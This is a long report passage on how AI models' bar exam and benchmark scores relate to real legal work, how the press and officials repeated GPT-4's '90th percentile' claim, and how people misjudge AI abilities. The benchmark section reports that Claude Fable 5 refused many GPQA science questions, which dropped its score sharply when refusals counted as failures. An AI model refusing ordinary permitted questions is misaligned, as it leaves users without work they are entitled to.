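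Later models helped more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave upper-level students either OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before answering, or Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources first. Productivity rose on five of six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. According to Michigan Law (2025), the students' work was considerably better on four of the tasks but no better on the contract-drafting task. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations (invented cases or facts) as students without AI, while those using o1-preview produced more.

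Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a further trial with about 100 students. Those who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pull together legal sources did 50% to 70% better on that task, and they also did better on the next one, when nobody had AI. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

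In two years the measured effect on quality grew from slight to large. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota worked on all three studies, but the tasks differed, so the trend is only suggestive. The participants were students doing fairly structured work, and practising lawyers might gain less.

### How often legal research goes wrong

Multiple-choice exams don't require citations, so they can't measure how often a model invents or misreads one. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured this for tools sold to lawyers by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They wrote more than 200 legal queries and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it included a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

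The three commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered accurately 65% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In another, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The vendors had promoted their tools as largely free of such errors. The legal research site LLRX (2026) advises caution with these figures because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

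More recent measurements use a stricter standard. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Drozdov, Chen and colleagues had practising US attorneys write 413 research questions, each with a list of points that a correct answer must include. The thirteen models tested, all released between February and June 2026, could search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer counted as correct only if it included every listed point and its citations checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct, although it earned 85.4% of the available marks with partial credit.

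The two figures differ because a typical question has nine criteria. A model that met each one 85.4% of the time, independently, would meet all nine only about 24% of the time. The actual rate was higher, so the misses must cluster in the harder questions. Across all models, answers to 29.5% of questions missed at least one of the most important criteria.

Claude Opus 4.8 was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. The test without tools was the closest in the study to exam conditions, and its result supports the view that remembering the law helps only a little in legal research. Drozdov and colleagues used a model to grade the answers, but on the criteria that three attorneys also checked, it agreed with the majority of them 87.4% of the time, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another.

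Scores have risen since. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard (2026), dated 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, and the next four models were within one point. These scores appear to come from the 208 questions reserved for testing, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes AI systems' results on law-firm assignments, such as reviewing a takeover target's contracts for clauses that a change of ownership would affect. In November 2026 the leading system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the criteria but passed only 20.8% of the assignments in full.

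Whether 20.8% is a bad result depends on how a firm uses the drafts. If a lawyer checks them, a draft that meets 94% of the requirements could save hours, and the student trials suggest that imperfect help is valuable. If a firm sent the drafts out unchecked, about four in five would be flawed. These percentages also don't show how models compare with lawyers, who might occasionally miss a criterion under the same conditions.

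### Do better test scores go with better work?

Some useful work closely resembles an exam, and models do it well. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026), sixteen contracts professors wrote and answered questions of the kind students bring to office hours. They then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. They preferred the systems' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of the systems' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. A high law-exam score would have predicted this result fairly well, because a student's question, like an exam question, is short and comes with its facts.

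*Legal Research Bench* allows a rough check for open-ended work. It reports each model's score without tools, which resembles a closed-book exam, and its score as a researcher with tools. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between partial credit without tools and fully correct answers with tools is 0.65, so the closed-book score accounts for about 42% of the variation between models in fully correct answers.

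| Model | Partial credit without tools | Fully correct with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.0% (1st) | 42.9% (1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.8% (joint 2nd) | 20.8% (10th) |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.3% (8th) | 31.2% (4th) |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.7% (12th) | 27.6% (7th) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 42.6% (13th) | 12.6% (13th) |

The best and worst models are the same in both columns, but the order of the others changes a lot. With only thirteen models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.88. Both scores also come from the same questions, so an exam on one set of topics would probably predict research on another set less well than this comparison suggests.

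Question-and-answer tests separate the strongest models very little. In October, the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, were Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at about 88% and within 0.3 points of one another. On the research leaderboard three weeks later, Fable 5.1 and Argon were near the top at about 55%, while Fable 5 was ninth with 49.5%. Models that did well on one test still tended to do well on the other, but the *LegalBench* leader did not lead the research leaderboard.

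The gap is wider between science questions and agentic work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA's science questions but passed only 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of models working as agents. The 93% also depended on letting an older model answer the questions that Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, its score fell to 55.6% and its rank among models fell from second to 94th. A user whose work triggers such refusals would care about the lower score.

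Exam results are a better guide to progress over time than to differences between rival models. ChatGPT got about half of the multiple-choice bar questions right in 2023, and the models of early 2026 got around 90%. Over much the same period, AI went from slightly improving law students' work to improving it a great deal. The same broad advances in training and reasoning probably explain both. There are exceptions, though. When Salinas and colleagues had a model rank newer systems on the professors' questions, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

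Romero and colleagues also cite evidence that human and AI errors are correlated when researchers have a good measure of difficulty, so a model that improves on questions people find hard has probably improved on other hard questions too.

### What to infer from a rank

If a model scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, a law firm can reasonably expect it to explain a settled rule correctly. If the next version does clearly better on new questions, the firm can expect it to be more capable in general, at least until scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models. A low score is a warning, but not a conclusive one. For example, GLM-5.1 was next to last in the closed-book comparison but finished seventh of thirteen once it could search.

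The firm can't infer from the percentile how often a research memo will miss a controlling case. To find that out, it could give the model some finished matters and have its lawyers check the results. A health service considering a chatbot for patients would need to watch real patients use it, as Bean and colleagues recommend. Both tests cost far more than looking up a percentile. In a review of AI in law, Kapoor and others observed that the capabilities with the most impact in legal work are the hardest to measure (cited in Reiter, 2025, *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*).

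## How did the press and the public read the claims?

Most journalists repeated GPT-4's bar exam rank much as OpenAI had stated it, and a few inflated it. The rank reached them without its most important detail, the group of people it was based on. In experiments, people expect a model's abilities to follow human patterns, so they misjudge what it can do. Those experiments didn't use percentile headlines, though, so it is only an inference that the headlines changed public beliefs about AI.

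### From a footnote to "90% of lawyers"

In a footnote to their draft, quoted in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4 with candidates from "a recent exam administration" and found it "approaching the 90th percentile". A careful reader could tell that the score fell just short of the 90th percentile and that the comparison was with a single sitting, but not that the sitting was in February.

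OpenAI had published its own wording a day earlier. In its technical report, it described a score "around the top 10% of test takers" on a simulated bar exam in the abstract, and wrote in the introduction that the score "falls in the top 10%". Dropping "around" made almost no difference, since GPT-4 was at about the 89th percentile on the February chart. But OpenAI also omitted that the comparison was with one sitting, which hid the gap between the 90th percentile and the 62nd, GPT-4's estimated rank among first-time candidates.

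Karen Sloan of Reuters wrote on 15 March 2023 that GPT-4 was in the "90th percentile of actual test takers". "Actual" presumably meant human, but readers could easily take it to mean the usual mix of candidates. Sloan's opening claim that AI could now outperform most law school graduates on the bar exam has held up better, since GPT-4 still scored higher than about 62% of first-time takers in the later estimate. Sloan also disclosed that two of the four researchers worked for Casetext and quoted the bar examiners' reply that lawyers have skills "AI cannot currently match".

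ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, ran a story whose headline, *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, was bolder than its text. The story said the score "approaches" the 90th percentile, reported that two of the researchers had marked the essays, and included their warning that GPT-4's answers contained errors. But it wrongly said that GPT-4 had taken every section of the July 2022 exam, when only the written questions came from that sitting.

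Vice's *The New GPT-4 AI Gets Top Marks in Law, Medical Exams* attributed the scores to OpenAI and, like Semafor, said that the exams were simulated. But Vice took OpenAI's statement that it had done no specific training for the exams to mean that the system sat them without "studying". Martínez, by contrast, suggests that GPT-4 retains so much of its training text that it in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open.

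Other writers went further than OpenAI. Koetsier's launch-day story for Forbes was titled *GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar*. Most people who take the exam aren't lawyers yet, and if readers took "lawyers" to mean people who had qualified, the closest estimate puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile. Koetsier also credited GPT-4 with top ranks on "at least 34 different tests". That is the number of rows in OpenAI's table, several of which put GPT-4 below the 50th percentile. Al-Sibai's article for Futurism was titled *OpenAI's GPT-4 Just Smoked Basically Every Test and Exam Anyone's Ever Taken*, although GPT-4 had done no better than guessing on a school mathematics contest. In the article, Al-Sibai did profess to be as sceptical as spooked.

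At the legal site Above the Law, Joe Patrice quoted Casetext's statement that GPT-4 had beaten the average candidate, which is true even against first-timers, but gave no percentile. Patrice concluded that the exam was at fault, because the examiners had defended a test that "a computer can now easily game".

These stories are a small selection of the coverage. They show what kinds of distortion occurred, but not how common each kind was.

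### The correction

Martínez posted the re-analysis on 18 May 2023, about nine weeks after the launch, and Reuters covered the dispute that year. Other outlets reported it only after a journal published the re-analysis on 30 March 2024, more than a year after the original claim. They included Live Science, Fast Company Middle East and Tech Brew, which ran *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*

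The original claim reached a mass audience within weeks. Casetext listed *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert* among those that had noticed the study. This suggests that many more people heard the claim than the correction, but the evidence is weak because Casetext was advertising its work and would choose the most famous names.

Some coverage of the correction was also wrong, but in ways that made GPT-4 look worse. Live Science put GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of first-time candidates and its essays at the 15th. Martínez's abstract gives those figures for people who passed, and the 62nd and 42nd for first-timers. Live Science also wrote that GPT-4 reached the top 10% only against people retaking the exam, but the February candidates included many first-timers too.

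Tech Brew got the percentiles right but gave GPT-4's total score, 297, as its multiple-choice score, which was about 158. In 2025, about a year after the journal article, *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, a paper by other researchers, accurately reproduced the figures from Martínez's correction. It also criticised Katz and colleagues for presenting only GPT-4's best performances, but they had reported an average over all their runs for the multiple-choice half.

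The original figure has stayed online in several places, including a BestColleges article for students, *OpenAI's GPT-4 is Here. It's Passing More Exams* (2023), and the research institute RTI's copy of the magazine article by the bar examiners' Andreas Oranje. The table shows the claims still on each publisher's page on the date a copy was saved.

| Publisher | Date of copy | Rank claimed for GPT-4 | Martínez's estimate among first-timers |
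|---|---|---|---|
| Casetext | November 2025 | 90th percentile on both halves | 79th on multiple choice, 42nd on written |
| RTI | March 2026 | 90th percentile on multiple choice | 79th |
| Bucerius Law School | May 2026 | top 15% | 62nd |
| BestColleges | August 2026 | 90th percentile | 62nd |
| Illinois Tech | September 2026 | 90th percentile | 62nd |

The 90th percentile is accurate for the February candidates, and publishers rarely revise old news stories and press releases. But a reader who finds one today cannot tell that the rank depends on which sitting of the exam is used.

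### Why a hard exam impresses people

The bar exam tutor Sean Silverman told Sloan that the bar result drew so much attention because people know the exam is hard. He thought they might be less impressed by a pass on a test for high-schoolers, such as the SAT.

This reaction comes from a sensible way of judging people. Suppose an observer thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong candidates solve 60% of hard problems and 95% of easy ones, while weak candidates solve 10% and 70%. By Bayes' rule, the observer should update as follows.

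| What the observer sees | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Success on a hard problem | 86% |
| Success on an easy problem | 58% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 14% |

Success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one are the most informative results when judging a candidate's ability. This inference works only if the candidate finds the same problems hard as other people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason this way about AI when that condition fails, a habit they call "human projection".

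Researchers tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but it was about as likely to miss a problem that most people solved as one that most people failed.

Participants then predicted how either a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) would do on these problems, and were paid for accuracy. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 percentage points, participants lowered their forecast by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was close to zero.

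Their expectations also changed as the example predicts. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail a problem that people find easy than after seeing it fail a harder one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a harder problem.

This is an unusually clear case in which a task's difficulty for people was irrelevant to a model. On the text tasks in *HUME*, people's and models' scores were moderately correlated, so some projection would have been justified. Models newer than GPT-3.5 also make fewer mistakes on school mathematics. The experiment shows that people project human difficulty onto models, but the size of the error depends on the model and the task.

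### Using a model for too much

In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects the habit. They made an easy and a hard set of problems. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants chose between a human and the AI 60 times, seeing after each choice whether their pick had solved the problem. They then chose one or the other for 10 more problems of each kind.

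Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would give an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on everything and 10.1 for using people on everything. Dividing the work is therefore the best policy, but a person who believes in a single scale of ability will see the AI's large lead on hard problems and conclude that it must be better at easy ones too.

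Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how they presented the AI. For 59 participants it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and for 58 it was a neutral "black box". In the chatbot group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Only 55% of the chatbot group divided the work correctly, compared with 73% of the black-box group. The groups were small, and the p-value for the difference in correct division was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had also chosen the success rates to make overuse likely, so 34% isn't an estimate of how often people overuse AI in general.

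Projection can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot on the site ParentData, had misunderstood the question. Parents had rated the answers equally useless, but some misunderstandings were more natural than others. In the researchers' example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice about baby food.

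The 454 participants who saw the stranger mistakes lost 80% more confidence in the chatbot, on the researchers' measure of beliefs, than the 451 who saw the more natural ones. Afterwards, 39% of the first group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the second. Only about 6 people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) went on to use it, so the evidence on actual use is limited. Dewey's answers are mostly useful, and how strange a mistake was indicated little about how often Dewey made mistakes.

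A bar exam headline reports success on a task people find very hard. If readers reason as these participants did, the headline should raise their expectations of the AI a lot, and a silly mistake by the AI the next day should lower them a lot.

### How far does one result spread?

A reader impressed by a model's law exam result might expect more of it in law, in all office work or in everything. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise in this way across 79 tasks, from school subjects and law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements.

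For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change, so the data can't show how often people generalise in ordinary life. They trained a small language model, BERT, on the responses to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to affect expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom had little effect on expectations about arithmetic.

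On this evidence, the bar exam result would have raised expectations mainly for law and subjects that people associate with it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) points to a wider effect. In its experiment, people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the two results are compatible because people see some pairs of abilities, such as mathematics and physics, as closer than others, such as mathematics and literature.

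People can misjudge a model even when they generalise from one question to a related one. Vafa and colleagues found cases in which people who saw Llama-2 70B, an open model, answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer a second, which it got wrong. In one case, it calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't pick out the morally wrong act in a pair of short scenarios.

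A more capable model can therefore answer a smaller share of its user's questions correctly. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and the user realises this and asks it nothing else, so it is always right. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and the user assumes that it can do all three. If the user asks it equal numbers of each kind of question, it is right two-thirds of the time.

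The researchers then measured how well people's expectations matched eight models. Their score, from 0 to 1, is high when people are confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about questions it gets wrong. They varied how confident a user must be before relying on the model. For a user who requires 99% confidence, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

| Confidence required | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
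|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when the required confidence was 50% or 90%, and lowest when it was 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that reversal is weaker than the ranking suggests. At 99%, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. The score at that level is almost exactly one minus people's average confidence on the questions the model got wrong, so people would have given both Alpaca and GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on the questions each model got wrong. The score also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, and GPT-4 makes fewer than the small models, so a cautious user might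 still run into fewer errors with it. The expectations were BERT's predictions of what people would think, not the judgements of people who had used GPT-4.

People tend to start from human behaviour when they predict an AI model's decisions, as well as its answers to test questions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what AI models would choose in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what the models chose.

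### Did the headlines change public opinion?

Surveys don't show the public rating AI more highly than specialists do, as they might if percentile headlines had convinced people that AI was better than most professionals. Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that its staff and US adults largely agreed on what AI could already do.

Experts and the public disagree about AI's future, and the public usually expects less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the US public expected 10%. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to have a good effect on medical care (84% against 44%) and on jobs (73% against 23%). These answers also depend on beliefs about adoption and who will benefit, so they are a poor measure of how capable people think AI is.

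Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) comes closer, with a survey that asked people how much of their work AI can do. Their estimates exceeded what Anthropic's usage records show people doing with its models. Anthropic notes that the survey overrepresented heavy users. The gap also needn't mean the estimates were wrong, because people may have good reasons not to use AI for a task it could do.

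None of this rules out an effect of the headlines in 2023. By 2026 many people had used chatbots, and that experience could have replaced any impression they got from reading about the bar exam. Anthropic's staff could also have been wrong in the same direction as the public.

Martínez worried mainly about how inflated estimates would affect people's conduct. He suggested that they could lead lawyers, judges and people representing themselves to use GPT-4 for legal work it couldn't do, and could make law students careless about learning to analyse a case. These are plausible predictions, but he had no data on anyone's behaviour and presented them only as predictions. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which consultants with GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities, though those misjudgements needn't have come from anything the consultants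 had read.

The black-box experiment gives some reason to expect that wording matters, since people used the AI more sensibly when the researchers described it less like a person. A percentile also describes a model like a person, by ranking it among human candidates. A direct test would show one group "top 10% of test takers", another "62nd percentile of first-time candidates" and a third "passed the bar exam", then ask each group to predict which legal questions the model will get right.

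## What use did governments make of the claims?

Between 2023 and 2026, officials and their expert advisers repeated comparisons between AI and people in several prominent documents, mostly to show how fast AI was improving. None of those documents based a policy on a model's rank. Lawmakers decided which models a rule would cover by the amount of computing used in training, although some later added looser comparisons with human experts.

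### A test for influence

A mention in an official document is weak evidence of influence, because officials often open with interchangeable examples. A claim shaped policy only if officials cited it, an argument in their document depended on it, and a decision followed from that argument. For example, a model's rank would have shaped policy if a regulator wrote that the model had beaten 90% of bar candidates, concluded from this that it was competent to advise tenants facing eviction, and licensed it for that purpose. The rank would not have shaped policy if the regulator mentioned it only in the introduction and licensed the model because of a successful trial with tenants.

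An argument depends on a claim if its conclusion loses support when the claim is deleted. This test can't detect influence that nobody wrote down. For example, a minister who read in March 2023 that GPT-4 had outscored nine in ten candidates might have called a meeting about AI without recording why.

### The median human at calculus

In October 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on what AI could do and what risks it posed. To illustrate the speed of progress, the paper reported that GPT-3.5 had scored below most humans on calculus questions and that GPT-4 had scored "around the median human level".

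This matches OpenAI's results for the AP Calculus BC exam, where GPT-3.5 ranked near the bottom and GPT-4 near the middle. If those results were the source, the "median human" was a typical American school student who had chosen an advanced calculus course. Most adults would do far worse. If, for example, only one adult in ten knew enough calculus to attempt the exam, the median exam taker would be at about the 95th percentile of adults. Leaving out the reference group made GPT-4 look weaker here, although it had made the model look stronger on the bar exam.

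The paper's conclusion that AI risk needed more research would have been just as well supported without the calculus result. In the same passage, the paper described how image generators had gone from simple, blurry pictures in 2014 to high-quality ones by 2022, and how the computing used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. It also said that models did worse when someone reworded a familiar question and struggled with long tasks.

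The UK government stated that the paper was not a policy position. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the summit in June, four months before the paper came out. Countries at the summit agreed to support an international scientific report on AI safety, but there is no evidence that GPT-4's calculus score influenced that decision.

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, has a chapter meant to separate hype from reality. It describes models by the work they could do, such as translating, retrieving information and drafting documents and code. The report repeats the summit paper's figure for the growth of computing but not its calculus comparison. The committee also warned that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk, although GPT-4's exam ranks had been public for almost a year. It wanted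 mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

### The Chief Justice and the bar exam

John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, devoted his 2023 annual year-end report on the federal courts to AI (US Courts, *Chief Justice Roberts Issues 2023 Year-End Report*, 2023). He wrote that law professors reported "with both awe and angst" that AI apparently could earn Bs on law school assignments and pass the bar exam.

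Roberts was more careful than much of the press had been. He attributed the claim to professors, added "apparently", and mentioned a pass, which was a safer claim than a percentile rank.

After making the claim, he predicted that legal research might soon be unimaginable without AI, and that AI tools could help people who can't afford a lawyer find and fill in court forms. But he also predicted that human judges would be around for a while, for reasons unrelated to exams. He argued that professional tennis can replace line judges with cameras because a ball either hits the line or doesn't, whereas many legal decisions involve grey areas. A judge at a sentencing may need to interpret a quivering voice or a moment's hesitation. An appeal court may have to decide how the law should develop, which existing information can't settle.

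Roberts would probably have expected more from machines if he had relied on the bar exam as evidence of legal ability. He gave more attention to lawyers' use of AI that had invented court cases, a failure the exam doesn't test. Fortune (2024) noted that his report appeared days after fake citations turned up in a case involving Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer.

In a commentary on the report, Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who has brought suits against AI companies, objected that Roberts gave no evidence for his claim that many AI applications "indisputably" help the courts. He also thought Roberts treated invented citations as a fault in one product, when they are a normal result of how language models work. Both objections concern reliability, and passing the bar exam wouldn't resolve either of them.

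Roberts announced that several committees of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, would consider how courts should use AI. This modest step was needed because lawyers were already using AI, not because of an exam result.

In August 2025 the judiciary published a draft evidence rule, Rule 707, for public comment. It would hold some machine output to the standard for expert testimony. The rule would apply when a party offers the output without an expert witness and the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The standard requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. A high exam rank wouldn't meet it, because the judge would have to assess how the machine reached the particular result.

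### Charts with a human line

In 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers charted AI performance against human performance in *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of that year's Economic Report of the President. The chart covers six benchmarks, including ImageNet and two versions of SQuAD, up to about 2020. Its scale sets AI's initial performance on each benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0.

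For a test scored by errors, the plotted value is

(human error − program's error) / (first program's error − human error).

The result therefore depends on which people and which first program the chart uses. The two people who labelled ImageNet photographs in 2014 had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. If the chart's first program got 28% of images wrong and a later one got 8% wrong, the later program would be at −0.13 measured against the more accurate person, just short of human performance, and at +0.25 measured against the other, well above it. If the chart had instead begun with an older program that got 50% wrong, the same later program would be at −0.06 against the more accurate person, about half as far from the human line.

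The economists printed two warnings with the chart. One cited researchers who object to how benchmarks aggregate performance, and the other cited Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about sudden leaps.

The chapter suggested that comparing AI with human performance might help show when AI could replace workers, but it used its chart to make a narrower point. AI had approached human performance at very different rates on different tests, partly because some kinds of data were easier to get. The chapter's forecast of which workers AI would affect didn't use these comparisons. It was based on how exposed each job's tasks are to AI and how complex the tasks are. The chart also didn't include GPT-4's exam ranks, which were a year old by the time the chapter came out.

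Stanford HAI's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, has a better-known chart of this type. In the 2024 edition, the curve for each benchmark rises towards a horizontal line marking the human baseline, and some curves cross it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reprinted the chart with a note that the human baseline varies by task and tends to reflect expert performance on the harder ones. The paper is by economists at the Federal Reserve Board and the Brookings Institution, who write that the views are their own.

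Readers of the chart need that note. Suppose ordinary people score 60% on a test and specialists score 90%. A model that scores 75% is at 125% of the human line if the line represents ordinary people, but 83% if it represents specialists. When the line represents ordinary people on some tests and specialists on others, a model whose curve has just crossed it may be better than a typical person or better than most specialists.

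Baily and colleagues used the chart in their introduction to show that AI could now do things once thought distinctively human, such as competition mathematics. In a footnote, they wrote that researchers disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about practical tasks. They also cited a proposal to measure how well people and AI work together.

"Generative AI at the Crossroads" examines whether generative AI will raise productivity once, as the light bulb did, or keep prompting further inventions, as the electric dynamo did. The paper expects more than a one-time gain, based on evidence about adoption, related inventions and AI's use in research. It also cites field studies in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with AI and programmers finished tasks 56% faster. It compares AI with human performance on benchmarks to illustrate the technology's progress, but its conclusion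 does not depend on that comparison. It also reports a McKinsey survey in which 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, so AI's passing the human level on benchmarks had not yet changed most of these firms' profits.

### Evidence that arrives first

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which countries agreed to support at Bletchley Park, came out in January 2025. Its 96 experts included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. After they finished writing on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early results for its o3 model. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the project, added a note saying that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some tests. He also wrote that there was no public information about what the model could do in the real world.

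Comparisons with human experts were some of the only evidence available. The experts describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If governments act early, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared. Test results are available on the day a company announces a model, while evidence from its use takes months or years. This probably explains why officials keep citing comparisons with people but have been reluctant to base much on them.

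In the chapter on capabilities, the experts warned that AI systems differ significantly from people in what they can do and how consistently they do it. For example, models fail more often at counting and arithmetic when the numbers involved were rare in their training data, while a number's rarity hardly matters to a person who knows how to add.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes one comparison with people that led to a decision, by an AI company rather than a government. In experiments on planning the production of biological weapons, a model sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. In response, the company raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The experiments tested the dangerous task itself rather than exam performance. The report recommends no specific policies.

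### From exam scores to task length

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* put much less weight on exams. The economists, now working for President Trump, wrote that leading AI systems were "vastly better than humans at many exams and tasks". But they said the systems struggled with long sequences of actions and couldn't carry out substantive projects by themselves or fully replace even a remote executive assistant.

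The economists therefore suggested looking at the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They reported that this length had doubled every seven months for six years. They repeated the passage in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's 2026 Economic Report of the President, and added a chart of software tasks that models complete half of the time. The chart runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

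Within two years, the White House's main chart of AI capability changed from scores relative to human performance to task length, measured in hours of human work. Both compare AI with people, but task length has no maximum, so it can keep rising after a model has beaten everyone on an exam. The figures also go out of date quickly. At the reported rate, task length would triple in eleven months, so the remark about executive assistants describes AI in January 2026, not at the end of that year.

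The Council of Economic Advisers cited human exam performance only to explain why it wasn't enough. The Council named no exam and gave no percentile, and its point about task length didn't depend on the comparison. The comparison was published in 2026, so it couldn't have caused the main policies the Council described, which came earlier. A law of July 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment immediately, an order later that month sped up permits for data centres, and an order in December aimed to reduce barriers created by the states. Officials may have seen similar claims before then.

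The second international report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February. The experts began its introduction by writing that leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do, neither of which they could do reliably when ChatGPT launched. As in the UK's summit paper, the comparison shows how fast AI has changed.

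Most of the chapter on capabilities explains why such results can mislead. The experts described an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests before release but worse in real use. They wrote that many tests are outdated, contaminated or limited to a narrow set of tasks. In large software evaluations, the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The experts concluded that AI's capabilities are difficult to assess with a single metric.

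The press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report made a stronger claim than the report's introduction. The release, carried by the Australian news agency AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), states that AI had "exceeded PhD-level expert performance" on science benchmarks. The introduction says AI did as well as the experts, and the chapter on capabilities says it matched and sometimes exceeded them. The release was not wrong, since some systems did score higher, but it left out the finding that AI matched the experts. It did mention that performance was still uneven and that systems failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

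The organisers expected the findings to inform discussion at that month's AI Impact Summit in India. Like the first report, the second makes no specific policy recommendations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026) pointed out. Its opening claim about exams therefore supports no particular decision, though it may have helped persuade readers that AI deserved their attention.

### What lawmakers wrote instead

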